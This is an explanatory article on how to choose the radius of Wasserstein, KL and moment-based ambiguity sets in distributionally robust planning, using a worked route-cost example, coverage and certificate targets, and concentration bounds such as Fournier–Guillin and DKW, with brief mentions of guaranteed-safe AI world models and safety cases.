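# Choosing the Size of Ambiguity Sets in Distributionally Robust Planning

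## What an ambiguity set is and what its radius controls

Distributionally robust optimization is a way of choosing a plan when the probabilities of its outcomes are uncertain. Ordinary stochastic optimization assumes one probability distribution and picks the plan with the lowest expected cost under it. The robust version uses a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost across that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) credits the name to a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye. Researchers now apply the method to investment portfolios, power systems, control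 and machine learning.

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) say that the set should be large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the planner needlessly cautious.

### From one estimate to a set

A planner almost never knows the true distribution of outcomes, but has a record of past ones. The simplest approach is to give each of the N recorded outcomes a probability of 1/N and treat the result as the true distribution. This estimate is called the nominal distribution, and the obvious plan is the one with the lowest average cost under it.

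The obvious plan is subject to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the best estimate favours options that were overestimated. As the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, the choice need not be bad, but its estimate is too optimistic.

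The robust planner solves a different problem:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)]$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $X$ is the set of available plans, $Z$ is the uncertain outcome, and $\ell(x,Z)$ is the loss from plan $x$ if $Z$ happens. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the candidate distributions $P$ for $Z$. For a fixed plan, the maximum is the plan's worst case over the distributions in $\mathcal{P}$. The minimum is then the smallest of these worst cases across all plans.

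Distributionally robust planning can be pictured as a game in which the planner chooses a plan and an adversary, having seen it, picks the distribution from the set that maximizes the plan's expected cost. The adversary is a device for thinking about the maximum and does not imply that the world is hostile. The resulting worst-case expected cost is the plan's certificate. If the true distribution lies in the set, the plan's true expected cost cannot exceed it.

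The ambiguity set is usually a ball containing every distribution whose distance from the nominal distribution is at most the radius $r$. A larger radius gives the adversary more distributions to choose from, so the certificate either rises or stays the same.

The radius matters for AI safety research. Proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, often called guaranteed safe AI, need a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Any bound on the chance of harm is relative to that model. If the model is a single estimated distribution, errors in it can make the bound wrong. An ambiguity set represents uncertainty about the model in a form that a proof can use, and the radius determines how much error in the model the guarantee covers.

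### Three kinds of set, on one small example

Suppose each trip on a route has a cost between 0 and 1, and the uncertain outcome $Z$ is the cost of the next trip. The planner has records of 100 trips, with a mean cost of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The nominal distribution gives each recorded trip a probability of 1/100, so the ordinary estimate of the expected cost is 0.30. The adversary can push the mean above 0.30 by an amount that depends as much on the kind of distance the radius measures as on the radius itself.

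**The Wasserstein ball.** This set is

$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : W_1(P, \hat{P}) \le r\}, \qquad W_1(P,\hat P) = \min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_\gamma |Z - \hat{Z}|$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the nominal distribution and $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing its outcomes $\hat Z$ with the outcomes $Z$ of $P$. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand. Each $\gamma$ is a set of instructions for carrying sand from one pile to make the other, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest instructions. (The subscript 1 means that the cost of a move grows in proportion to its length. Other versions charge more steeply for long hauls.)

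This adversary changes the outcomes. With a radius of 0.05, it can raise the cost of all 100 trips by 0.05 each, as long as no trip then costs more than 1. Or it can leave 90 trips unchanged and raise the other ten by 0.50 each. Either change uses the whole budget and raises the mean cost by 0.05.

The adversary cannot raise the mean by more than $r$, because the rise is the average of new cost minus old cost, which is at most the average distance moved, and the budget limits that distance to $r$. The adversary can achieve a rise of exactly $r$ by moving every recorded cost the same fraction $t$ of the way towards 1. The average distance to 1 is 0.70, so the average move is $0.70t$, and $t = r/0.70$ uses the whole budget. The worst-case mean is therefore **0.30 + r** for every radius up to 0.70.

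The same reasoning applies when a plan's loss is a function of the outcome. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the outcome, the worst-case expected loss is at most the nominal expected loss plus $rL$. Kuhn and colleagues derive this bound from the duality theory of optimal transport. Using a Wasserstein ball therefore penalizes plans that are sensitive to small changes in the outcome.

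**The KL ball.** KL divergence compares two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}) \le r\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log \frac{P(Z)}{\hat P(Z)}\right]$$

Swapping the two arguments gives a different set. The adversary can't add trips to the 100 on record or alter their figures. It can only change the probability assigned to each trip.

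Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, gives the best way to do this: the weight on each outcome should grow exponentially with its cost, in proportion to $e^{\beta z}$ for some $\beta$ that the radius determines. For small radii the result follows by hand. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on a trip of cost $z$ is close to $(1 + \beta(z - 0.30))/100$. The mean then rises by $\beta$ times the variance, which is $0.04\beta$. The KL divergence this uses up is about half of $\beta^2$ times the variance, or $0.02\beta^2$. Setting $0.02\beta^2 = r$ and solving for $\beta$ gives a worst-case mean of about

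$$0.30 + 0.20\sqrt{2r}$$

The next term in Lam's expansion depends on the skewness of the costs. If the recorded costs had a skewness of 1, this term would add about 0.003 at a radius of 0.05, so the approximation is good enough for comparisons at this scale. The formula is exact at every radius when the nominal distribution is Gaussian and the cost is linear in the outcome. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst distribution in that case is the nominal one shifted towards higher cost.

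The mean increases with the square root of the radius, so it rises fastest when the radius is small. A KL radius of 0.01 adds 0.028 to the mean, and doubling that increase takes four times the radius.

A KL ball can only reweight the recorded costs, though. If all 100 trips had cost exactly 0.30, a KL ball of any size would contain only the nominal distribution, while a Wasserstein ball would still raise the worst case to 0.30 + r. More generally, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the true costs vary continuously, a KL ball of any radius around the recorded data excludes the true distribution. This is because every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the recorded values, where a continuous distribution puts none. The certificate can still be high enough even when the set excludes the true distribution.

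**The moment-based set.** The third family ignores distance between whole distributions and constrains only their means and covariances. Kuhn and colleagues give the version that Delage and Ye proposed:

$$\mathcal{P} = \left\{P : (\mathbb{E}_P[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}_P[Z]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma \right\}$$

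The estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the sample mean and covariance, and the two slacks $\gamma_1 \ge 0$ and $\gamma_2 \ge 1$ act as a radius. The first condition keeps the mean inside an ellipsoid around its estimate, and the second caps the spread around $\hat\mu$. For the single route, the conditions require a mean within $0.20\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ of 0.30 and an average squared deviation from 0.30 of at most $0.04\gamma_2$. The worst-case mean is $0.30 + 0.20\sqrt{\gamma_1}$, provided $\gamma_1$ is no larger than $\gamma_2$ and the result stays below 1.

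With both slacks at their minimum, the ambiguity set fixes the mean cost and caps the standard deviation, but the adversary can still choose any distribution within those limits. One distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.20 has half its trips costing 0.10 and half costing 0.50. Another has 22% of trips costing nothing, 22% costing 0.60 and the rest costing 0.30. If a trip costing more than 0.55 means a missed connection, the first distribution never produces one and the second does so more than a fifth of the time. The two are equivalent for a planner who cares only about the mean cost, but one who cares about missed connections has to guard against the second.

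The same numerical radius therefore means different things in different families. For the route, the worst-case mean comes out as follows:

| Value of $r$ (or $\gamma_1$) | Wasserstein ball | KL ball (approx.) | Moment-based set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.310 | 0.328 | 0.320 |
| 0.05 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.345 |
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.363 |

A Wasserstein radius has the same units as the outcome, so a planner can ask whether an average error of 0.05 in the recorded costs is plausible. KL divergence has no units, and $\gamma_1$ is measured in squared standard deviations. Two published radii can be compared meaningfully only after converting each into its effect on the certificate.

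### The two extremes, and what happens between them

At radius zero, a Wasserstein or KL ball contains only the nominal distribution, so the robust problem reduces to the ordinary one and is again subject to the optimizer's curse. A moment-based set can't be reduced to the nominal distribution this way. Even with $\gamma_1 = 0$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, it contains every distribution with the estimated mean and no more than the estimated spread. The route's worst-case mean then returns to 0.30, but the worst-case chance of a missed connection stays above its recorded frequency.

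At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, so the adversary can put all the probability on the worst one. The problem then becomes classical robust optimization, as Rahimian and Mehrotra note, which ignores probabilities and optimizes for the worst outcome. On the route, the Wasserstein ball reaches this extreme at a radius of 0.70, where the worst-case mean is 1.

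A KL ball contains only distributions that reweight the recorded trips, so if none of them cost more than 0.80, the worst-case expected cost can't exceed 0.80 at any radius. With 100 recorded trips, putting all the weight on the most expensive one takes a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6. Increasing the radius beyond that doesn't change the worst case.

Pure worst-case planning is safe but often useless, because every route on which a trip could conceivably cost 1 gets the same score of 1, and the planner has no grounds for choosing among them. Investment gives a less extreme example. Kuhn and colleagues report a result of Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that as the radius of a Wasserstein ball around the estimated returns goes to infinity, the best portfolio splits the money equally among all available assets, so the data on the individual assets no longer affect the decision.

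An intermediate radius can change which plan the planner chooses, depending on the family of ambiguity set. Suppose a second route has a slightly higher mean, 0.35, but a much smaller standard deviation, 0.05. A Wasserstein radius adds $r$ to both means, so the planner never switches to the second route. A KL radius adds $0.20\sqrt{2r}$ to the first mean but only $0.05\sqrt{2r}$ to the second, so the planner switches once the radius exceeds about 0.056.

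This difference holds generally. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) finds that the worst distribution in a small Wasserstein ball is, to a first approximation, the nominal one with each outcome shifted in the direction that raises cost. The increase in expected cost therefore depends on how steeply cost responds to the outcome, which is the same on both routes. In a small KL ball, the increase depends on the variance of the cost under the nominal distribution. A planner who worries that every record slightly understates the true cost has reason to use a Wasserstein ball. A KL ball suits a planner who trusts the individual records but suspects that bad trips are more common than their share of the 100 suggests.

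## Deciding what the radius has to guarantee

The same data can require very different radii, depending on what the planner wants to guarantee. For the route with 100 recorded trips, the standard error of the mean cost is 0.02, so a Wasserstein radius of 0.033 gives a bound on its expected cost that holds about 95% of the time. A planner choosing among twenty such routes needs a radius of about 0.056 for the same confidence. The radius usually has to be even larger for the set to contain the whole distribution of costs.

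### Four targets, from strongest to weakest

Let $P_0$ be the true distribution, $c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(x,Z)]$ the true expected cost of plan $x$, and $\hat C(x) = \max_{P \in \mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$ its certificate. The planner picks the plan $\hat x$ with the lowest certificate and tolerates a failure probability $\eta$, often 5%. The targets are:

1. Coverage: $\Pr(P_0 \in \mathcal P) \ge 1-\eta$.
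2. A uniform guarantee: $\Pr(c(x) \le \hat C(x) \text{ for all } x \in X) \ge 1-\eta$.
3. Validity for the chosen plan: $\Pr(c(\hat x) \le \hat C(\hat x)) \ge 1-\eta$.
4. Validity for one plan $x$ fixed before anyone sees the data: $\Pr(c(x) \le \hat C(x)) \ge 1-\eta$.

Coverage implies the uniform guarantee, a result that Kuhn and colleagues state as a theorem. The proof takes three lines:

- With probability at least $1-\eta$, the set $\mathcal P$ contains $P_0$.
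- Whenever it does, $c(x) \le \hat C(x)$ for every $x$, because a maximum over a set is at least the value at any member.
- This happens for all plans on the same draws of the data, so all the inequalities hold together with probability at least $1-\eta$.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of plans or the form of the loss, so it holds even for a loss the planner chooses afterwards. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that coverage also gives a lower bound, since the best case over the set can't exceed the true cost.

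A uniform guarantee protects every plan, including the chosen one. But a guarantee can protect the chosen plan without holding for all the others. If a route has a true mean of 0.60 and an unlucky certificate of 0.58, the uniform guarantee has failed, but this does no harm to a planner who has another route certified at 0.33 and would choose that route instead.

A certificate can be much less likely to be valid for a chosen plan than for one fixed in advance. Suppose twenty routes all have a true mean of 0.30, and each has an independent record of 100 trips. At a radius of 0.033, each certificate is valid with probability 95%. But the planner takes the route with the lowest certificate, which is valid only if all twenty certificates are at least 0.30. The probability of that is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

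Kuhn and colleagues describe the standard fix for a finite list of plans, which is to divide the failure probability among them. With twenty routes, each gets 0.25%, so the margin rises from 1.6 to 2.8 standard errors, which gives the radius of 0.056. If the plans form a continuum, the planner can apply the same argument to a grid of plans, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension.

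Validity for the chosen plan does not imply validity for every plan fixed in advance, since certificates for plans that are never chosen may be poor. Validity for the chosen plan still ranks higher because selection usually makes it harder to achieve.

Some published radii guarantee something weaker than validity for the chosen plan. They guarantee only an upper bound on the cost of the best possible plan, the one a planner would choose knowing $P_0$. The chosen plan costs at least as much as the best plan, so the bound can hold for the best plan and still be too low for the chosen one.

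### Why a set can miss the truth and still give valid certificates

A certificate depends on the ambiguity set only through the expected costs of the available plans. The true distribution can lie outside the set in ways that don't affect those costs.

The two distributions from the missed-connection example show this. Suppose half the trips in the record cost 0.10 and half cost 0.50, while in truth 22% cost nothing, 22% cost 0.60 and the rest cost 0.30. Turning the recorded distribution into the true one means moving trips by about 0.16 on average, so a Wasserstein ball around the record needs that radius to contain the truth. But both distributions have a mean of 0.30, so the certificate for the mean cost is valid even at radius zero. For the chance of a trip costing more than 0.55, a radius of about 0.011 is enough, because it lets the adversary move 22% of trips, the true share, from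 0.50 to just over 0.55.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) shows that the smallest radius giving valid certificates is never larger than the smallest radius giving coverage. However, the certificate radius depends on the loss and the list of plans, so the planner has to recompute it when either changes.

When trip costs vary continuously, a KL ball that only reweights recorded trips has zero probability of containing the true distribution, whatever its radius. But a radius of $r = 1.645^2/(2 \times 100) = 0.0135$ still gives the route a certificate of 0.333, the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound.

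Lam proves a general version of this, using a ball with the two arguments of the KL divergence swapped, which makes little difference at small radii. For a fixed plan, the worst-case and best-case costs over the ball are the ends of a confidence interval for the true cost. The interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows, and Lam's simulations are consistent with this. Covering all plans at once requires a larger ball, and how much larger depends on how the plans' costs vary together. These results hold only in the limit of large samples, whereas the three-line proof works at any sample size for which the planner can establish coverage.

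Guo also found the gap in 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, using Wasserstein balls centered on the observed returns, with radii set by resampling the data. None of the balls contained the true distribution, according to a numerical proxy for the distance, but all of their certificates were valid. The proxy is rough, with an average error of about 25% in a small check against exact distances.

### Disappointment and excess cost

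All four targets concern whether a bound is high enough, which is a separate question from whether the plan is good. Kuhn and colleagues use a different measure for each.

Out-of-sample disappointment is the amount by which the chosen plan's true expected cost exceeds its cost under the nominal distribution:

$$c(\hat x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\hat x, Z)]$$

The optimizer's curse tends to make this gap positive on average. The certificate adds a margin to the nominal cost and is valid exactly when the disappointment is no larger than that margin.

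Excess risk, or excess cost, compares the chosen plan with the best one available:

$$c(\hat x) - \min_{x \in X} c(x)$$

Suppose the planner picks a route with a nominal cost of 0.30 and a certificate of 0.333. The route's true mean is 0.36, and the best alternative's is 0.35. The disappointment is 0.06 and the certificate is invalid, but the route is only 0.01 worse than the best alternative. Conversely, at a radius of 0.70 every route gets a certificate of 1, which is always valid, but the planner may well pick the worst route.

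Guo shows that coverage limits excess cost. If the true distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$, every distribution in the ball is within $2r$ of it. When losses change by at most $L$ per unit change in the outcome, the best plan's certificate is then at most its true cost plus $2rL$. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its own certificate, which is no higher than the best plan's, so its excess cost is at most $2rL$. For the routes, this bound is 0.10 at a radius of 0.05. A larger radius makes coverage more likely but weakens the bound.

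In practice the radius may not affect excess cost at all. Guo ran 25,000 simulated stock-ordering problems in which sets centred on a fitted model had an average radius of either 10 or 27. The larger radius raised coverage from 95.5% to 99.1%, but the average excess cost was 1.22 in both cases, because in this problem the radius adds the same penalty to every plan. The choice of nominal distribution affected the decisions more than the radius did. Sets centred on the raw data contained the true distribution only 91% of the time, yet their excess cost was 0.68.

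### What the 95% ranges over

In the frequentist reading, 95% coverage describes the procedure that turns data into a set. If we repeatedly recorded a fresh 100 trips on the same route and built a set from each record, 95% of the sets would contain the true distribution, which stays fixed. The 95% does not apply to the particular set in hand. For example, a rule could ignore the data and return the set of all possible distributions 95% of the time, and a set containing only one absurd distribution the other 5%. This rule would also have 95% coverage, but a planner who received the absurd distribution would know that the set had failed.

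The Bayesian reading keeps the data fixed and treats the model as uncertain. The planner starts with a prior probability for each candidate model and updates these probabilities on the 100 trips to get a posterior. A 95% set then holds 95% of the posterior probability. The recent paper *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, for example, builds ambiguity sets from the posterior.

The two readings treat selection differently. In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed, and so is the chosen plan. If every plan's certificate is valid with posterior probability 95%, then the chosen plan's is too, and the planner doesn't need to correct for the number of plans. However, this protection depends on the quality of the prior. A planner whose prior is too optimistic about all twenty routes will still get worse results than expected.

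Aiming for a Bayesian guarantee can also allow a smaller set. *Near-Optimal Ambiguity sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2015) identifies the smallest convex set that meets a particular Bayesian guarantee when data are plentiful, and shows that popular sets built as confidence regions are necessarily much larger. The same objection to confidence regions also arises in multi-step planning.

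A coverage figure may also average over different problems. In Guo's stock-ordering simulations, one method covered the truth 95.5% of the time overall, but its coverage ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size. A planner who knows what kind of problem they face should look at the figure for that kind.

Finally, a certificate bounds an expected cost, not the cost of the next few trips. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects radii by how often the certificate covers the average cost of a finite batch, and distinguishes this from covering the true mean or the whole distribution. On the route, even if the true mean is 0.30, the average of the next ten trips will exceed 0.333 about 30% of the time.

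### How fast the radius should shrink

As the record grows, the nominal distribution gets closer to the true one, so the radius can shrink. In *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) compare the loss that the ambiguity set adds with the sampling error, which falls as $1/\sqrt N$. For bounded outcomes and suitably smooth losses, they find three kinds of behaviour, depending on whether the added loss shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, at the same rate, or more slowly.

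The rate refers to the effect on cost, so how the radius itself scales depends on the distance. A Wasserstein radius increases the route's cost by an amount proportional to the radius, so the critical radius scales as $1/\sqrt N$. For a KL radius, the increase is proportional to the square root of the radius, so the critical radius scales as $1/N$. The increase is also proportional to the square root of $\gamma_1$, the slack on the mean in a moment-based set. Blanchet and Shapiro measure Wasserstein radii by the transport cost before taking any root, so their critical radius is also of order $1/N$ for the version that squares the length of each move.

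For the route, these rules give the following rises in the worst-case mean, measured in standard errors:

| Shrinkage of the effect | KL radius | Wasserstein radius with the same effect | Rise, 100 trips | Rise, 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N^2$ | $0.28/N$ | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| At $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N$ | $0.28/\sqrt N$ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Slower than $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | $0.28/N^{1/4}$ | 4.5 | 14 |

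If the effect of robustness shrinks faster than the sampling error, it stops mattering. The certificate for a fixed route is valid 56% of the time with 100 trips and 51% with 10,000, falling towards 50%.

At the critical rate, the margin stays a fixed number of standard errors. With the constants in the table, the certificate for a fixed route is valid about 92% of the time at either sample size, and a planner who wants 95% can raise the constant. The certificate still converges to the true cost.

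If the effect shrinks more slowly, certificates for fixed plans are almost certain to be valid, but the added caution is more than sampling error can justify. Blanchet and Shapiro say that radii chosen for coverage typically fall into this case, and advise using them only when the planner expects conditions to differ substantially from those in the data. However, this depends on the dimension of the outcomes. For a single cost per trip, standard concentration bounds give a Wasserstein coverage radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and slower rates begin when outcomes have three or more dimensions.

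A radius that never shrinks is the extreme case. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) recalls a result for a planner who wants the probability of underestimating an expected cost to fall exponentially as data accumulate. The least conservative estimate that achieves this is the worst-case expected cost over a KL ball whose radius equals the required rate of decay. With the KL radius fixed at 0.03, the route's certificate stays about 0.05 above the true mean however many trips the planner records.

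### Matching the target to the situation

A planner who makes the same kind of decision many times, with fresh data each time, can tolerate some invalid certificates if the average cost is low. Guo bounds the average excess cost by $2L$ times the average radius, plus the probability that coverage fails times the largest possible excess. For the routes, a radius of 0.05 with a 5% failure rate gives a bound of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Raising the radius improves this bound only if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

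Basing many decisions on a single dataset is riskier, because if that dataset is one of the unlucky 5%, every plan based on it may have an invalid certificate.

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to hold for plans its reviewers haven't seen. A bound for one fixed plan is little help when the system chooses its own plans. A uniform guarantee is enough if the reviewers can specify every plan and loss in advance. Otherwise, coverage is the safer target, because it also protects against losses they didn't specify.

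| Situation | What the radius should guarantee | What the planner accepts in return |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one plan fixed before seeing the data | Validity for that plan | No protection after a switch to another plan |
| A single decision among several plans | Validity for the chosen plan, usually through a uniform guarantee | A radius that grows with the list of plans |
| Repeated decisions, each with fresh data | Low average excess cost | Some invalid certificates |
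| Repeated decisions from one dataset | A uniform guarantee over all the plans and losses in use | A small chance that many certificates fail together |
| A safety case | Coverage, or a uniform guarantee over every plan the system could choose | More caution than sampling error alone would justify |

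## Setting a Wasserstein radius from a concentration bound

A planner who wants coverage needs to know how far the nominal distribution is likely to be from the true one. A concentration bound gives an upper limit on the probability that a nominal distribution built from N samples is more than a given distance from the true one. The planner sets this upper limit equal to the tolerated failure rate, solves for the distance, and uses it as the radius.

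### The Fournier and Guillin bound

The standard bound for the Wasserstein distance comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned it into a formula for the radius, under two assumptions:

- The N recorded outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, $P_0$. If that distribution drifts, the planner can give recent outcomes more weight, but then needs a different bound.
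- $P_0$ has light tails, meaning that $A = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\exp(\|Z\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a > 1$. Extreme outcomes are then exponentially rare. Bounded outcomes, such as the trip costs, always satisfy this.

For outcomes with $d$ components, where $d$ is not 2, the bound is

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P_0, \hat P) \ge r\big) \le c_1 \exp\!\big(-c_2 N r^{\max(d,2)}\big) \quad \text{for } r \le 1.$$

(For $r$ above 1 the exponent on $r$ is $a$, and two components need a slightly more complicated formula.) Setting the right-hand side equal to the failure probability $\eta$ gives the radius

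$$r = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

which applies once N is large enough to bring it down to 1.

With light tails, the failure probability appears only inside a logarithm, so demanding more confidence increases the radius only slightly. Fournier and Guillin also give a bound for distributions with only a few finite moments. This bound has an extra term that falls as a power of N and $r$ instead of exponentially. With about three finite moments, cutting the failure probability by a factor of 1,000 makes the radius this term requires roughly ten times larger. For dependent data, such as successive states of a Markov chain, they bound the expected distance but not the probability of a large distance.

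The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$, $a$ and $A$. Unless the outcomes are bounded, the planner has to assume an upper limit on $A$, because $A$ is a property of the unknown distribution and the data can't supply a limit. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the constants can be worked out from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but the resulting ball excludes the true distribution with probability far below $\eta$. They recommend the formula as theoretical justification and advise planners to tune the actual radius by resampling or cross-validation.

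### What each extra dimension costs

With $d > 2$ components, the radius shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data for three components and 1,024 times as much for ten.

A cleverer proof can't remove it in general. Suppose the outcomes are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and measure the distance between two outcomes by their largest difference in any component. The points within $s$ of a recorded outcome fill at most a small cube of volume $(2s)^d$, so N records have at most $N(2s)^d$ of the true probability within $s$ of them. The rest has to travel further than $s$ to reach a record. Adding this up over $s$ gives

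$$W_1(P_0,\hat P) \;\ge\; \int_0^{\frac12 N^{-1/d}} \big(1 - N(2s)^d\big)\,ds \;=\; \frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,N^{-1/d}.$$

This holds for every possible record. With nine components and 100 records, the distance is at least 0.27, in a cube where no two outcomes are more than 1 apart. Fournier and Guillin use a similar argument to show that their rate is the best possible for general distributions.

The distance shrinks faster for some distributions. If $P_0$ puts all its probability on two points, the distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ regardless of the number of components. If ten components all depend smoothly on one underlying variable, their values lie on a curve, and the rate is closer to that for one dimension than for ten.

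Explicit constants arrived later. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, reworked the earlier proofs to get numbers that applied scientists could use. For outcomes in the same unit cube, the bounds on the expected distance come out as follows:

| Components | Bound | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.42/N^{1/2}$ | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
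| 3 | $3.72/N^{1/3}$ | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 5 | $2.09/N^{1/5}$ | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 9 | $1.82/N^{1/9}$ | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

With nine components and 100 samples, the bound is 1.09, which is useless because it is larger than any distance possible in the cube. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 220 billion samples.

Fournier shows that with four or more components, these constants are at most about 5.6 times too large. In high dimensions, even a small error in the constant leads to an enormous error in the sample size. Fournier's lower bound for evenly spread outcomes implies that reaching an expected distance of 0.1 in nine dimensions takes at least about 1.2 million samples. The upper bound's constant is less than four times as large as the lower bound's, but it gives a sample size about 180,000 times as large.

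These are bounds on the expected distance, and a 95% radius has to be larger. Let $D$ be the greatest distance between two possible outcomes. Replacing one of the N records changes $W_1(P_0,\hat P)$ by at most $D/N$. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single sample can change much, then implies that the distance exceeds its expected value by more than

$$D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2N}}$$

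with probability at most $\eta$. For 100 records, $D = 1$ and a 5% failure probability, this addition is 0.122, and it is the same in every dimension. For the single route, Fournier's constant then gives a 95% radius of 0.242 + 0.122 = 0.364.

### A better radius for the single route

In one dimension there is a much better way. Let $F_0(z)$ be the true probability that a trip costs at most $z$, and $\hat F(z)$ the recorded share of such trips. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves:

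$$W_1(P_0,\hat P) = \int_0^1 |F_0(z) - \hat F(z)|\,dz \;\le\; \max_z |F_0(z)-\hat F(z)|.$$

The inequality holds because the interval has length 1. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality says that the largest gap exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% with N = 100 gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{200}} = 0.136.$$

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.136 therefore has at least 95% coverage for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. The worst-case mean is 0.436.

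No radius that works for every such distribution can be much smaller. Suppose half of all trips cost 0 and half cost 1. The Wasserstein distance is the gap between the recorded share of expensive trips and one half. With 100 trips, this gap is at least 0.10 about 5.7% of the time, so the radius has to be at least 0.10 to cover that case.

Covering the whole distribution takes a radius about four times the 0.033 needed for a route fixed in advance, mostly because the 0.033 relies on a large-sample approximation and the recorded standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that costs lie between 0 and 1 and holds at any sample size, gives a margin of 0.122 for one fixed route. Covering the whole distribution adds only 0.014 to that margin.

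Applied papers often use a simpler formula:

$$r = D\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{1}{1-\text{confidence}}}$$

This gives **0.245** for the route. The formula comes from concentration results in which the probability of a distance above $r$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-Nr^2/(2D^2)}$ once $N$ is large enough. The required $N$ depends on $r$ and the dimension, but the formula omits this condition. Fournier and Guillin point out that the earlier results of Bolley, Guillin and Villani estimated this probability only for rather large distances.

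The formula is exactly twice the McDiarmid addition above. Half of it covers the random variation of the distance around its expected value. The other half leaves 0.122 for the expected value itself, which the formula doesn't include a term for. This is more than enough in one dimension, where the average gap between the two curves at any given cost is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. The expected distance is therefore at most 0.05, about a fifth of Fournier's figure.

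In nine dimensions, a radius of 0.245 is far too small. The record is always at least 0.27 from the uniform distribution on the cube, so a ball of radius 0.245 around the record never contains that distribution. The coverage is therefore zero, although the planner believes it is 95%. More data makes the shortfall relatively worse, because the formula's radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ while the actual distance shrinks only as $N^{-1/9}$.

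### Why a much smaller radius can be enough

Coverage is expensive in high dimensions because it protects against losses that no planner has. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a classical theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein to make the connection:

$$W_1(P_0,\hat P) = \max_f \; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f(Z)]\Big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit change in the outcome. A ball large enough to contain the truth therefore has to allow for the sampling error of the worst such function, chosen after seeing the data.

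One of these functions is the distance from an outcome to the nearest recorded outcome. Its average over the record is zero, but its true average in the nine-dimensional cube is at least 0.27, which is where the lower bound came from. A real loss would rarely be zero only at the 100 recorded outcomes.

For a loss fixed in advance, the calculation does not depend on the dimension. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ adds a safety margin of at most $rL$, where $L$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how steeply the loss responds to the outcome. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that the margin equals $rL$ when outcomes are unbounded and the loss keeps its steepest slope however extreme they become. The margin also equals $rL$ for the route, where $L = 1$ and the worst-case mean is $0.30 + r$.

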